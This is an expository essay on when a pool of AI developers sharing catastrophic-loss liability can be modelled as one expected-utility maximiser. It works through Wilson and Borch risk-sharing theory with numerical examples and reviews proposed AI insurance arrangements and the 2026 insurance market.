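# When a Pool of AI Stakeholders Sharing Catastrophic Risk Can Be Modelled as One Expected-Utility Maximiser

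## What it means for a pool to act as one decision-maker

A pool is a group whose members make a decision together under uncertainty and then divide the result. Wilson (1968) called such a group a syndicate in *The theory of syndicates*, which is also the name of the branch of economics that studies these groups. Three AI developers would form a pool if they agreed to share the cost of a catastrophe that their technology might cause, and had to decide together how much to spend on preventing it. Each developer has its own attitude to risk and its own opinion about how likely the catastrophe is. An analyst could predict their spending, or advise on it, much more easily by treating them as one decision-maker with a single attitude to risk and a single set of probabilities, but this is justified only under demanding conditions.

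A group can make choices that no single expected-utility maximiser would make. *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1989) describes a couple choosing between a tennis holiday in the Bahamas and a shopping trip to Paris. Each spouse would rather stay at home than go on the other's trip, so they cannot agree on either one. Yet both may agree to toss a coin between the two. An expected-utility maximiser who preferred staying at home to each trip would also prefer it to any lottery between them.

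### The basic terms

Developers A, B and C hold assets of $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion (the figures are invented). All three use software that may contain a hidden flaw. If it does, the flaw will destroy $30 billion of their combined $60 billion unless a joint testing programme finds it first.

An *expected-utility maximiser* assigns a number, its utility, to each amount of money it might end up with, weights each number by the probability of that outcome, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose each developer's utility is the natural logarithm of its assets in billions of dollars. If B sees a 3% chance of losing $10 billion of its $20 billion, its expected utility is 0.97 × ln 20 + 0.03 × ln 10, or about 2.975, which is also the utility of having $19.59 billion for certain. B would therefore pay up to about $410 million to remove a risk that costs $300 million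 on average, and this willingness to pay more than the average loss is called *risk aversion*.

*Risk tolerance* is the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion and is measured in money. For a utility function u and wealth w, it is −u′(w)/u″(w). When a risk is small, the most a member will pay to avoid it, above the average loss, is roughly the variance of the loss divided by twice the member's risk tolerance, so doubling the tolerance halves this extra amount. With logarithmic utility, risk tolerance equals wealth, so it is $10 billion for A and $30 billion for C.

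*Cautiousness* is the rate at which risk tolerance rises with wealth so, despite the name, a high value does not mean that a member is careful. It is 1 for A, B and C, because an extra dollar of assets adds a dollar of risk tolerance. It is 0 for a member with exponential utility, whose risk tolerance is the same at every level of wealth.

A member's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world. For example, A might put the chance of the flaw at 6%, B at 3% and C at 2%. A state must be something the pool's decision cannot change. "The flaw exists" qualifies because testing changes only what the flaw costs, but "a catastrophe happens" does not, because the spending makes a catastrophe less likely. In *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society*, a survey of the field, Aase (2022) explicitly assumes that the members' actions do not change the probabilities.

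John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility its modern foundation in the 1940s, took probabilities as given and derived only utilities from a person's choices. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's choices among uncertain prospects satisfy his consistency axioms, an observer can recover both a utility function and a set of probabilities from the choices alone. Aase illustrates the idea with a choice between two bets that each pay 1,000 euros, one if a named football team finishes in the top three of its division and the other if a fair coin lands heads four times running. Anyone who picks the football bet must think its chance is better than one in sixteen, whatever the shape of their utility function. The odds of an AI catastrophe are not given in advance, so Savage's account is the one that fits. Wilson applied the same standard to groups, looking for the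 conditions under which a group's efficient behaviour satisfies Savage's axioms, with a "surrogate" utility and a "surrogate" probability assessment standing in for those of the members.

A *sharing rule* sets what each member receives or pays for each total outcome and each state. Sharing is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if no other division would benefit one member without harming another, with each member judging by its own utility and beliefs. For example, it is inefficient for B to bear all of a $10 billion loss if C could take on part of it for a fee that both find worthwhile.

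Many divisions are efficient, and they are told apart by their *member weights*, one positive number for each member. A division is efficient if it maximises the sum of the members' expected utilities, each multiplied by that member's weight. If A's weight rises while the others stay the same, A's share of the total grows in every state. The weights reflect how the bargaining came out, and efficiency alone does not determine them. Pazdera, Schumacher and Werker (2014), in *Cooperative Investment in Incomplete Markets Under Financial Fairness*, also require each member's claim on the pool to be worth exactly what that member put in, at prices the members have agreed on. This requirement does determine the weights, at least under certain conditions.

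### Two readings of "can be represented"

The claim that one decision-maker can represent a pool concerns only the pool's choices. In the working draft *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981) point out that a group may have only a partial ranking of its options. One project ranks above another if, however the members divide the second, some division of the first would leave them all better off. The imaginary decision-maker can fill gaps in this ranking but must not contradict it.

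A pool can act as one decision-maker in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, one utility function and one belief reproduce the pool's choices as long as the members keep to one particular sharing agreement. In the strong sense, the same utility function and belief reproduce the pool's choices under any efficient agreement. Aase divides his survey the same way, first taking the weights as fixed and then asking when different weights give the same ranking of decisions.

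Developers A, B and C satisfy the weak reading but not the strong one. With logarithmic utilities, efficient sharing gives each member a fraction of the remaining total that can differ between states but doesn't depend on the size of the total. The weighted sum of their expected utilities then reduces to the expected logarithm of the total, plus a term that no joint decision can change. The probabilities in that expectation are averages of the members' own probabilities, weighted by the member weights. In Amershi and Stoeckenius's two-member example, the result is the simple average of the two beliefs.

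Suppose the developers' weights are 1, 2 and 3, in proportion to their assets. The pool's belief in the flaw is then (1 × 6% + 2 × 3% + 3 × 2%) ÷ 6, or 3%. Without testing, its expected utility is 0.97 × ln 60 + 0.03 × ln 30, which equals the utility of having $58.77 billion for certain, so it will pay up to about $1.23 billion for a programme that is sure to find the flaw. If the weights are instead 2, 2 and 1, the belief becomes (2 × 6% + 2 × 3% + 1 × 2%) ÷ 5, or 4%, and the limit rises to about $1.64 billion. The pool would therefore reject a programme priced at $1.5 billion under the first agreement and accept it under the second, although no developer's beliefs or preferences have changed. If all three developers had put the chance at 3%, the limit would have been about $1.23 billion whatever the weights.

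The second agreement is harsh on C, which brought $30 billion to the pool and is left with about $12 billion if there is no flaw. C would sign only if the others had some other leverage over it. Agreements that all three would accept freely differ less from one another, and the pool's belief varies less across them. So when the strong reading fails, the error may be small in practice, but the analyst has to check its size.

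The two readings differ in how much a modeller needs to know. On the weak reading, the modeller must know the sharing agreement before specifying the pool's utility or belief, and must start again when the members renegotiate. The pool bought the $1.5 billion programme because C had lost a negotiation over money, but someone who had estimated the pool's belief at 3% from its past spending might well conclude that the developers had learned something alarming. The weak reading is enough for a pool with a settled agreement that nobody expects to reopen.

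On the strong reading, the members can set the level of prevention first and argue afterwards about who pays. Pratt and Zeckhauser open with an example in which three medium-sized oil companies can buy a drilling lease together. They ask whether the companies must agree on how to divide the expenses and revenues before deciding whether to buy. They think this is a practical question, because members of such groups squabble and many opportunities are short-lived. Three developers weighing a safety programme shortly before a release would have the same trouble.

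A similar problem arises within each developer, which is itself a group of shareholders, managers and staff. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* describes two views of a firm's preferences. One takes literally the legal fiction that a corporation is an individual, and gives the firm its own beliefs and utility function. The other, which finance theorists hold and the courts have generally supported, is that a firm should decide according to its shareholders' preferences. An analyst who writes down "developer A's risk tolerance" has either adopted the first view or assumed that one person can represent A's shareholders.

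### Where the problem comes from

The problem grew out of insurance, and Pazdera and colleagues trace it to Bruno de Finetti's work on reinsurance treaties in the 1940s. *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) gave it its modern form. Borch took the companies' risks as given and described the efficient ways to divide them. He also found that a market in which every company accepts the going price of risk will not in general reach an efficient division, so the companies have to negotiate. Wilson let the group choose its risk as well as divide it. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) covers a special case in which explicit formulae derive the group's risk preferences and probabilities from those of its members. He turned to the general problem a year later. In *The Formation of Groups for Cooperative Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Rosing (1970) looked for conditions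 under which a group can rank its decisions before settling the division. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result, which concerns members with different beliefs. Pratt and Zeckhauser later took up the strong reading and, by their own account, completed the programme Wilson had started.

### What a modeller has to settle

Anyone who wants to put a single maximiser in place of a pool of developers, insurers or governments has to answer these questions, in this order:

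1. Who belongs to the pool, what do they decide together, and what does each stand to lose?
2. How would the members divide a given loss if they divided it efficiently?
3. If they agree on the probabilities, what is the pool's utility function, and does it change with the member weights?
4. If they disagree about the probability of catastrophe, is there still a single belief that reproduces the pool's choices?
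5. Which of the harms can one member take over from another, as it could take over a debt, and which stay where they fall?
6. Do the members have enough money to pay what the sharing rule demands of them in the worst states?
7. Will the agreement hold when new evidence arrives, when members can hide what they do, or when one of them wants to leave?
8. Do real groups and real risk pools behave as the model predicts?

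## Who would pool catastrophic AI risk, and what they would decide together

Developers A, B and C are an easy pool to describe because the example specifies their losses, their beliefs and the decision they share. Real candidates are harder to describe. Proposals from lawyers, insurers and policy researchers for spreading the cost of an AI catastrophe differ on who would pay, in what order, and whether those paying would decide anything together.

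### The proposals

The arrangement closest to the example is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests one in which the companies building the most advanced AI would insure each other against catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a statute under which, if a firm caused a catastrophe, the rest of the industry would pay whatever that firm could not pay. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes passing losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance.

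The Washington think tank CSIS recommends a different set of layers, modelled on the American law for nuclear accidents, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government bear the loss and charge developers a fee in return.

| Arrangement | Who pays, in order | Up to what limit | Who chooses what |
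|---|---|---|---|
| Developer mutual (Trout and colleagues) | The members' common fund, with outside insurers taking part of the risk | No figure given | Members, as owners, choose safety standards and joint research |
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | The firm at fault, then all other frontier firms in proportion to their riskiness | The whole excess | A statute sets the trigger and the formula; each firm chooses its own precautions |
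| Catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) | Investors, from money already on deposit, then the developer | $350–500 million at first | Investors choose whether to buy; each developer chooses its own precautions |
| Three-tier insurance (Stetler) | Private insurers, then an industry pool for recurring losses, with federally backed reinsurance for the worst events | The industry pool stops short of catastrophes | The government requires the cover; the industry runs the pool |
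| Layered federal backstop (CSIS) | Private cover, then all developers together, then the government | About $500 million, then the low tens of billions, then public money | Congress defines which events qualify and who certifies them |
| Government indemnity (Trout) | The government, which has collected a fee for each training run | What the government can pay | The government sets the fees; developers choose what to train and which research to support |

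Members of a mutual would have the most to decide together. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to coordinate safety practice, monitor the companies that own it and fund safety research, which each company would otherwise leave to its rivals. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) adds that members would review one another's incidents. Conventional insurers would contribute expertise and some money, but Trout and colleagues don't expect them to supply most of the capacity, so the developers would keep most of the risk. Trout had already raised the idea in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), where he argued that the government should make catastrophe insurance compulsory and saw a mutual as one check on monopoly pricing.

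It is hard to tell whether any developer would join. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, but it carries a disclaimer that their authorship implies no endorsement by their employers. Trout, Kvist and Dattani work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Under Friedman's scheme, how the loss is divided depends on whose system failed. Suppose a court orders A alone to pay $30 billion. A hands over its $10 billion and becomes insolvent. If the formula splits the remaining $20 billion in proportion to assets, B pays $8 billion and C pays $12 billion, which leaves them with $12 billion and $18 billion. If B had caused the same loss, B would have lost everything, and A and C would have kept $7.5 billion and $22.5 billion. A sharing rule can allow for this if each state's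 description includes who is at fault.

Friedman's actual formula is harder to fit into the theory. It would measure riskiness by inputs such as computing power, the size of a firm's models and its revenue from AI, all of which the firm chooses. A firm could then change its share of the loss by changing its business, whereas the sharing rules in Borch's and Wilson's work depend only on the total and the state. Friedman also leaves open when the industry's duty to pay would begin. It might begin when the firm at fault runs out of money, at a fixed sum, at a percentage of what the firm could pay, or when an official decides that it should. If an official decides, nobody would know the sharing rule until after the loss. Which firms count as the industry is a separate design question, according to a summary of the proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

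A catastrophe bond collects the money in advance. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, investors deposit money in it, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the deposit goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of the deposit a year, and they add four to six times that figure to reward investors for taking on a poorly understood risk, which makes the coupon 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, and Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

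At that price, risk aversion alone would probably not persuade a developer to buy. Suppose the catastrophe would halve B's assets, and that the bond pays either in full or not at all, so that the 2% is the yearly chance of a payout. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth twice as much to B after the catastrophe as without one. If B also put the chance at 2%, it would pay at most 3.9 cents for each dollar of cover. It would pay 10 cents only if it put the chance at 5.3% or more, and 14 cents only at 7.5% or more. B might still buy because a regulator required it or because its own shareholders wanted reassurance. Otherwise, buying would imply that B thought a payout much more likely than the estimate behind the price.

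In Stetler's scheme, an industry-run fund would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses and federally backed reinsurance would cover the worst events, so the fund he calls a "pool" is not one in the sense used here. In CSIS's version, developers do share a catastrophic layer. CSIS credits its figures of $500 million and the low tens of billions to Trout and colleagues, who describe the proportions in their own diagram as illustrative and discuss layers of about $500 million and $13 billion only as part of the nuclear scheme. CSIS's figures are best taken as orders of magnitude.

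On paper, Trout's indemnity removes the whole catastrophic loss from developers. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size must join and pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used and adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency estimates how bad each kind of disaster would be. Experts, including the developers, estimate how likely each one is in a regular survey, with payments designed to reward honest answers. The fees help to fund safety research. Developers contribute to the projects they favour, and the government adds to their money, giving more to a project with many contributors than to one with few.

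Some parties would bear part of a loss without having joined a pool. Trout and colleagues argue that a government cannot credibly refuse in advance to rescue a vital industry or help disaster victims, which makes it an insurer whether or not it has signed an agreement. Conventional insurers are exposed through "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Business customers are exposed too. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve months.

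These outsiders matter because a model of the pool includes only what its members could lose. If A, B and C owed $30 billion for a catastrophe that cost the public $100 billion, the pool's preferred testing budget would be too small for everyone else. Trout and colleagues suggest that the gap could be much wider, because an event with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce national output by several trillion dollars if it triggered a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

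### The state of the market in late 2026

Anthropic made the registration statement for its share offering public on 26 October 2026. Nearly a third of the statement's 335 pages concern risks, according to CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the passage on insurance, which the National Law Review reproduces, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

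Companies preparing to sell shares routinely list every risk their lawyers can identify, so the passage is a warning that doesn't measure what insurers can bear. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports firmer evidence from the same filing: Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit, insurance for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive, and its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

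The cover on sale is small by comparison. AI-specific policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the same newspaper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover by October 2025, enough to meet 1% of the loss facing A, B and C, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, relaying the *Financial Times*.

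So for now each large developer is mostly its own insurer. AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, more than 2,600 times the largest of those specialist policies. CSIS reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives, insurance subsidiaries that a company owns and funds itself. A captive can make self-insurance more orderly and may pass some risk to reinsurers, but it doesn't share one developer's losses with another.

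Insurers have meanwhile been gaining the right to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability cover took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed to use such exclusions, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (2026), by lawyers at Hunton, cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

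The insurer AIG obtained permission to use an AI exclusion but has said it has no current plans to do so, and the Hunton lawyers describe the rollout of exclusions so far as limited. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose argument CSIS relays, expect fears about AI's insurability to prove exaggerated because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is forming. They may well be right about a chatbot's bad advice or a faulty hiring tool, but their argument is much less reassuring about catastrophes, because the specialist market still offers cover only up to tens of millions of dollars.

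No pool of developers sharing catastrophic losses appears to exist. In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani were still arguing for a mutual, and CSIS was still urging Congress to prepare a federal backstop. China has gone furthest towards official support. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines calling for a national reserve system to back insurance for AI and other priority technologies, with pilot zones in three regions. The system is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and it would not make developers cover one another's catastrophic losses.

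### How likely the members think a catastrophe is

A pool's members also need beliefs about the risk, and people in the industry have published many estimates. Friedman, writing in October 2025, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the risk at between 10% and 25%, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50%. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median answer was 5%, and a tenth of the experts said 25% or more. An Anthropic researcher quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) gave a probability of more than 10%.

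Other forecasts sound far more alarming. Axios reported in October 2026 that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not treat the scenarios it rehearses as inevitable. By contrast, Reti and Weil's bond assumes an expected loss of 2% a year.

These figures describe different events. The survey asked about an extinction-level event, and the Anthropic researcher was talking about human extinction. Friedman gives Amodei's and Hinton's figures as estimates of "the risk", which he has just described as one of catastrophe caused by AI. The insiders in the Axios report mean something like a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Reti and Weil's 2% refers to losses under a particular bond. Someone could consistently think that a crippling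 cyberattack is likely next year and that extinction is very unlikely ever to happen.

The period matters just as much, and people often leave it out. Suppose two developers both say 10%, but one means within 10 years and the other within 75. If the danger is the same every year, the first estimate implies a yearly chance of about 1.05% and the second about 0.14%. Although the developers appear to agree, they would disagree by a factor of about seven over next year's insurance premium. A steady 2% a year comes to about 18% over a decade, which is within Amodei's range, but that 2% is the chance of a loss that a bond of a few hundred million dollars is meant to help pay for.

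No sharing agreement would operate after extinction, because no one would be left to pay or to collect. Trout points out that even governments cannot pay for a disaster of that kind. The survey's 5% and Hinton's 50% differ tenfold, but they are estimates of this uninsurable case. The gap may hint at how far people would differ about a $30 billion loss, but an analyst who put these numbers straight into a model of the pool would be guessing.

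Beliefs must also concern something the pool's decision cannot change. Amodei's estimate presumably allows for what Anthropic and its rivals will do about safety, which is what the pool would be deciding. Trout's survey would do better by asking how likely a named disaster is, within a stated period, for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. This ties each answer to a decision about the size of the training run. But to elicit beliefs in Savage's sense, the survey would have to ask about the underlying hazard, for example whether a certain training method leaves a flaw that current tests miss. Unlike the published estimates above, A, B and C's figures for the flaw are beliefs in that sense.

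A proposal in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) would help with the other half of the problem, the size of the loss. The American government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. If every insurer priced the same scenario, an analyst could at least see how far they disagreed about one event.

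### Which arrangements are pools in Wilson's sense

Wilson's theory applies to a group whose members make a joint decision that affects their total payoff and divide that payoff by a rule they fixed beforehand. Most of the proposals lack one of these two features.

Catastrophe bonds specify exactly who loses what, but they involve no joint decision. Each developer still chooses its own precautions, and investors choose only whether to buy. Reti and Weil discuss a version that pays out when AI losses across the whole industry pass a certain level. Even with that shared trigger, the developers would have nothing to decide together. Stetler's industry pool might well make joint decisions, but they would concern routine losses.

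Trout's indemnity comes a little closer, because developers would influence which safety research goes ahead. But each developer contributes separately, and a formula determines the outcome, which need not match anyone's ranking of the projects. The developers also share the cost of the research but not the losses from a catastrophe. Trout notes that the scheme can be seen as a tax on a harmful activity, which is the more natural way to model it.

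Shared residual liability divides losses among firms without requiring a joint decision, but it could lead to one. Friedman expects firms that must pay for each other's disasters to negotiate agreements on safety practices, outside audits and shared research, and he suggests an exemption from competition law to make this easier. Firms that signed such an agreement would be choosing the level of prevention together, and the theory would apply as long as the trigger was definite and their shares did not depend on their own conduct. The same is largely true of the industry layer of CSIS's backstop. Developers who are billed after a disaster form a pool in Wilson's sense only if they also make a decision together, such as setting a common testing budget.

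The mutual is the clearest case, because its members would own it, pay into it and decide through it what to spend on prevention. Whether they are in the position of A, B and C depends on the mutual's rules. They are if they fix their contributions before voting on a testing programme. But if they reopen the contributions at every vote, a member may oppose a good programme in the hope of a better share. None of the proposals for a mutual discussed here gives a formula for dividing a catastrophic loss among the members, and the analyst needs one to write down the pool's utility or its belief.

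## How to divide a loss efficiently

Borch's work on reinsurance supplies the formula that the proposals for a mutual leave out. In its simplest form, the formula assumes that the members agree on the probabilities, and it uses their attitudes to risk to determine what each should pay at every possible size of loss.

### Borch's condition

In state s, which has probability pₛ, the pool ends up with a total of xₛ and member i receives yᵢₛ. Member i has the utility function uᵢ and the weight kᵢ. The aim is to make the weighted sum of expected utilities,

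Σᵢ kᵢ Σₛ pₛ uᵢ(yᵢₛ),

as large as possible, given that the members' shares must add up to xₛ in every state. A division that achieves this is efficient, because any change that benefited one member without harming another would raise the sum. When all the members are risk-averse, the reverse is also true: every efficient division maximises the sum for some set of weights, apart from extreme cases in which a member's weight is zero.

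The shares in one state place no limit on the shares in another, so the members can solve the problem one state at a time. Consider moving a dollar from B to A in state s. The weighted sum gains A's weight times the probability of the state times A's marginal utility, which is the extra utility A gets from one more dollar. It loses the same product for B. If the two products differ, moving money towards the member with the larger one raises the sum. At the best division no transfer helps, so the product is equal for all members:

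kᵢ pₛ uᵢ′(yᵢₛ) = μₛ.

The number μₛ is what one more dollar in state s would add to the weighted sum. Since every member uses the same pₛ, dividing by it leaves

kᵢ uᵢ′(yᵢₛ) = λₛ.

This is Borch's condition for members who share a belief. In *A Theory of Insurance Premiums* (1985), Borch partly credited the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose earlier work he thought already contained the result.

You can also check a division without knowing the weights, because they cancel when you divide the condition for one state by the condition for another. If a dollar after a catastrophe is worth three times as much to A as a dollar without one, it must also be worth three times as much to B and to C. Otherwise two of them could both gain by trading dollars in one state for dollars in the other.

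### What the condition implies

Borch's condition ties all the shares in a state to a single number, λₛ. A higher λₛ means a higher marginal utility for every member, so every member has less and the total is smaller. Each total therefore corresponds to exactly one λₛ and one set of shares. If two states have the same total, each member must receive the same amount in both, no matter whose system failed. Aase's survey presents this result, the mutuality principle, as a main message of the theory. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate*, Aase (1993) imagines the members handing everything they have to a pool, whose clerk then pays each of them a share of the total. The clerk can calculate the shares from the total without knowing who caused the loss.

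Friedman's shared liability scheme breaks this principle, because A keeps more if B's system causes a given loss than if A's own system does. All three developers could gain by agreeing beforehand to even out these differences. The usual defence of making the firm at fault pay first is that it encourages care. Borch's condition takes the risks as given, so it leaves out this benefit.

Borch's condition also determines who should bear the next dollar of loss. Treat λ and the shares as functions of the total x, and differentiate the condition to get kᵢ uᵢ″ yᵢ′ = λ′. Dividing by the condition itself removes the weight:

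yᵢ′(x) = Tᵢ × (−λ′/λ),

where Tᵢ is member i's risk tolerance at its current share. The factor in brackets is the same for everyone. Since the members' parts of an extra dollar must add up to one dollar, that factor must equal one divided by the sum of their tolerances. So

yᵢ′(x) = Tᵢ ÷ (the sum of all members' risk tolerances).

A member with half the pool's risk tolerance bears half of the next dollar lost. A member who is indifferent to risk has infinite tolerance and, as Borch points out, should bear the whole dollar.

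When every member is risk-averse, an efficient division has each one pay part of every dollar lost. This counts against a strictly layered arrangement such as the backstop CSIS recommends, in which developers pay nothing until private cover runs out. Aase makes the same point about a deductible, the part of a loss that a policyholder bears before the insurance starts to pay. Between two risk-averse parties, a deductible can be efficient only if there is some other factor, such as administrative costs, hidden information or the policyholder's influence over the risk. Risk-sharing alone therefore doesn't justify layers, but they may still be sensible for AI, where all three of these factors are likely.

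### The three developers

From here on, developers A, B and C have exponential utility, with risk tolerances of $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. Since these tolerances do not vary with wealth, the asset figures used earlier no longer affect how a loss is divided efficiently, though this leaves open whether each developer could pay its share.

Let L be the pool's loss and zᵢ what member i pays, both in billions of dollars. With exponential utility, a member's marginal utility after paying zᵢ is proportional to e^(zᵢ/Tᵢ). The weight can absorb the constant of proportionality, so Borch's condition becomes

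kᵢ e^(zᵢ/Tᵢ) = λ.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

zᵢ = Tᵢ (ln λ − ln kᵢ).

The three payments must add up to L, and the three tolerances add up to 20. Writing K for the sum of the members' Tᵢ ln kᵢ, this means that L = 20 ln λ − K, or ln λ = (L + K)/20. Putting this back into the formula for zᵢ gives the sharing rule:

zᵢ = (Tᵢ/20) L + Tᵢ (K/20 − ln kᵢ).

A bears 50% of any loss L, B 30% and C 20%. Each member also pays or receives a fixed side payment, whether or not there is a loss, and the three side payments add up to zero. If the weights are equal, the side payments are all zero, and a $20 billion loss splits into $10 billion for A, $6 billion for B and $4 billion for C.

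This division passes the check that needs no weights. After the loss, a dollar is worth about 2.72 times as much as before to each of the three (e^(10/10) for A, e^(6/6) for B and e^(4/4) for C). If C had to bear the whole loss alone, a dollar would be worth e^(20/4), or about 148, times as much to C as before, while its value to A and B would not change. A wide range of deals in which C paid A and B to take on part of the loss would then benefit all three.

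If A's weight rises by about 10.5%, to e^0.1, and the others stay at 1, A receives $500 million in every state, $300 million from B and $200 million from C. A $20 billion loss then costs A $9.5 billion, B $6.3 billion and C $4.2 billion, but they still bear 50%, 30% and 20% of any further loss. Aase thinks treaties with fixed percentages and side payments are common in reinsurance.

The percentages change when the membership changes. If a government with a risk tolerance of $180 billion joined, it would bear 90% of any loss and the developers would bear 5%, 3% and 2%. The government would presumably want a large side payment in return.

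### When the percentages are not fixed

Fixed percentages are efficient only under convenient choices of utility functions. Borch, in *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance*, lists three classes that produce them: all members have exponential utility, all have logarithmic utility, or all have power functions with the same exponent. He thought each class too narrow for the range of attitudes found in the real world.

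Suppose instead a pool has one member with logarithmic utility and one with square-root utility. The logarithmic member's risk tolerance equals its wealth, and the square-root member's is twice its wealth. Borch's condition is k₁/y₁ = k₂/(2√y₂), so y₁ = c√y₂, where c = 2k₁/k₂. If the pool starts with $32 billion and the weights give c = 4, the members share as follows.

| Pool's loss | Left to the logarithmic member | Left to the square-root member | Logarithmic member's part of the next dollar lost |
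|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16 billion | $16 billion | 33% |
| $11 billion | $12 billion | $9 billion | 40% |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion | 50% |
| $27 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | 67% |

The square-root member takes most of a small loss because it is more willing to bear risk. But its risk tolerance falls faster as the pool's losses grow, so the logarithmic member takes a growing share of each further dollar. Fixed percentages can't reproduce this split. Renegotiation is also more complicated than for A, B and C, because changing the weights changes the members' shares of each further loss instead of only adding a fixed payment.

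Borch gives a more extreme example, in which one member has exponential utility and the other logarithmic. The logarithmic member's payment never exceeds a fixed sum, however large the loss becomes. The exponential member bears nearly all of the worst losses, much as a reinsurer does under a "stop loss" contract.

Aase argues that real decision-makers must be too varied for fixed percentages to suit them, because options and non-proportional reinsurance exist and are important. This is only moderate evidence, since the costs and hidden information that can justify a deductible could also explain many of those contracts.

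### What settles the side payments

Only the ratios between the weights matter, so three developers have two numbers left to settle. For A, B and C, these could be any two of the side payments, since any two determine the third.

The range can be wide. Suppose that only C uses the flawed software, that all three developers put the chance of the flaw at 3%, and that C would lose $20 billion without a pool. C would pay up to about $6.6 billion, in every state, for the others to take 80% of the loss. A would want at least $500 million for taking 50% of the loss, and B at least $300 million for taking 30%. Any total between about $0.8 billion and $6.6 billion can therefore leave all three better off, and every such agreement is efficient.

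A competitive market would choose one of them. Each developer trades at the going prices, and its position after trading must have the same market value as its position before. Aase shows that these budget constraints determine the weights. At the efficient division, a dollar payable only if the flaw exists would cost

0.03e ÷ (0.97 + 0.03e),

or about 7.8 cents. C passes on $16 billion of its possible loss, so it pays about $1.24 billion, of which A receives $776 million and B $465 million. If everyone put the chance at 6%, the price would be 14.8 cents and C would pay about $2.37 billion. A, B and C would still bear 50%, 30% and 20% of the loss. So although the probabilities cancel out of Borch's condition, the members need them to decide who pays whom.

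Bargaining can divide a loss very differently from a market. John Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the members' gains in expected utility, compared with having no agreement. Under it, C would pay about $4.8 billion in this example, nearly four times the market figure, and B would receive about $2.2 billion of that. *The Nash bargaining solution vs. equilibrium in a reinsurance syndicate* (Aase, 2009) finds that one solution can be a first-order approximation of the other in certain cases where companies use only proportional treaties, but the two are far apart here.

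B does so well because Nash's solution assumes there is no deal if anyone refuses. In practice, A and C could share the risk without B. Flåm (2002), in *Pooling, Pricing and Trading of Risks*, allows for this by looking for divisions in the core, the ones that no subgroup could improve on by sharing only among its own members. In the core, B could receive at most about $570 million. Flåm proves that suitable prices lead to a division in the core if members can transfer gains to one another, which members with exponential utility can do by paying money.

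### Whether a market would divide the loss efficiently

Borch's 1962 finding that price-taking companies do not in general divide risk efficiently seems to contradict this, but Flåm explains that Borch was asking whether each risk could be priced using only its own probability distribution, or summary figures such as its average and variance.

The example shows why such prices fail. Suppose two contracts each pay $1 billion with a probability of 3%, one if the flaw exists and the other after an unrelated event that costs the pool nothing. Their payouts have the same distribution, so on Borch's assumption they would have the same price. But at the efficient division, each developer values a dollar from the contract on the flaw 2.72 times as highly as a dollar from the other. All three would want to buy the first contract and sell the second, and nobody would take the other side of the trade.

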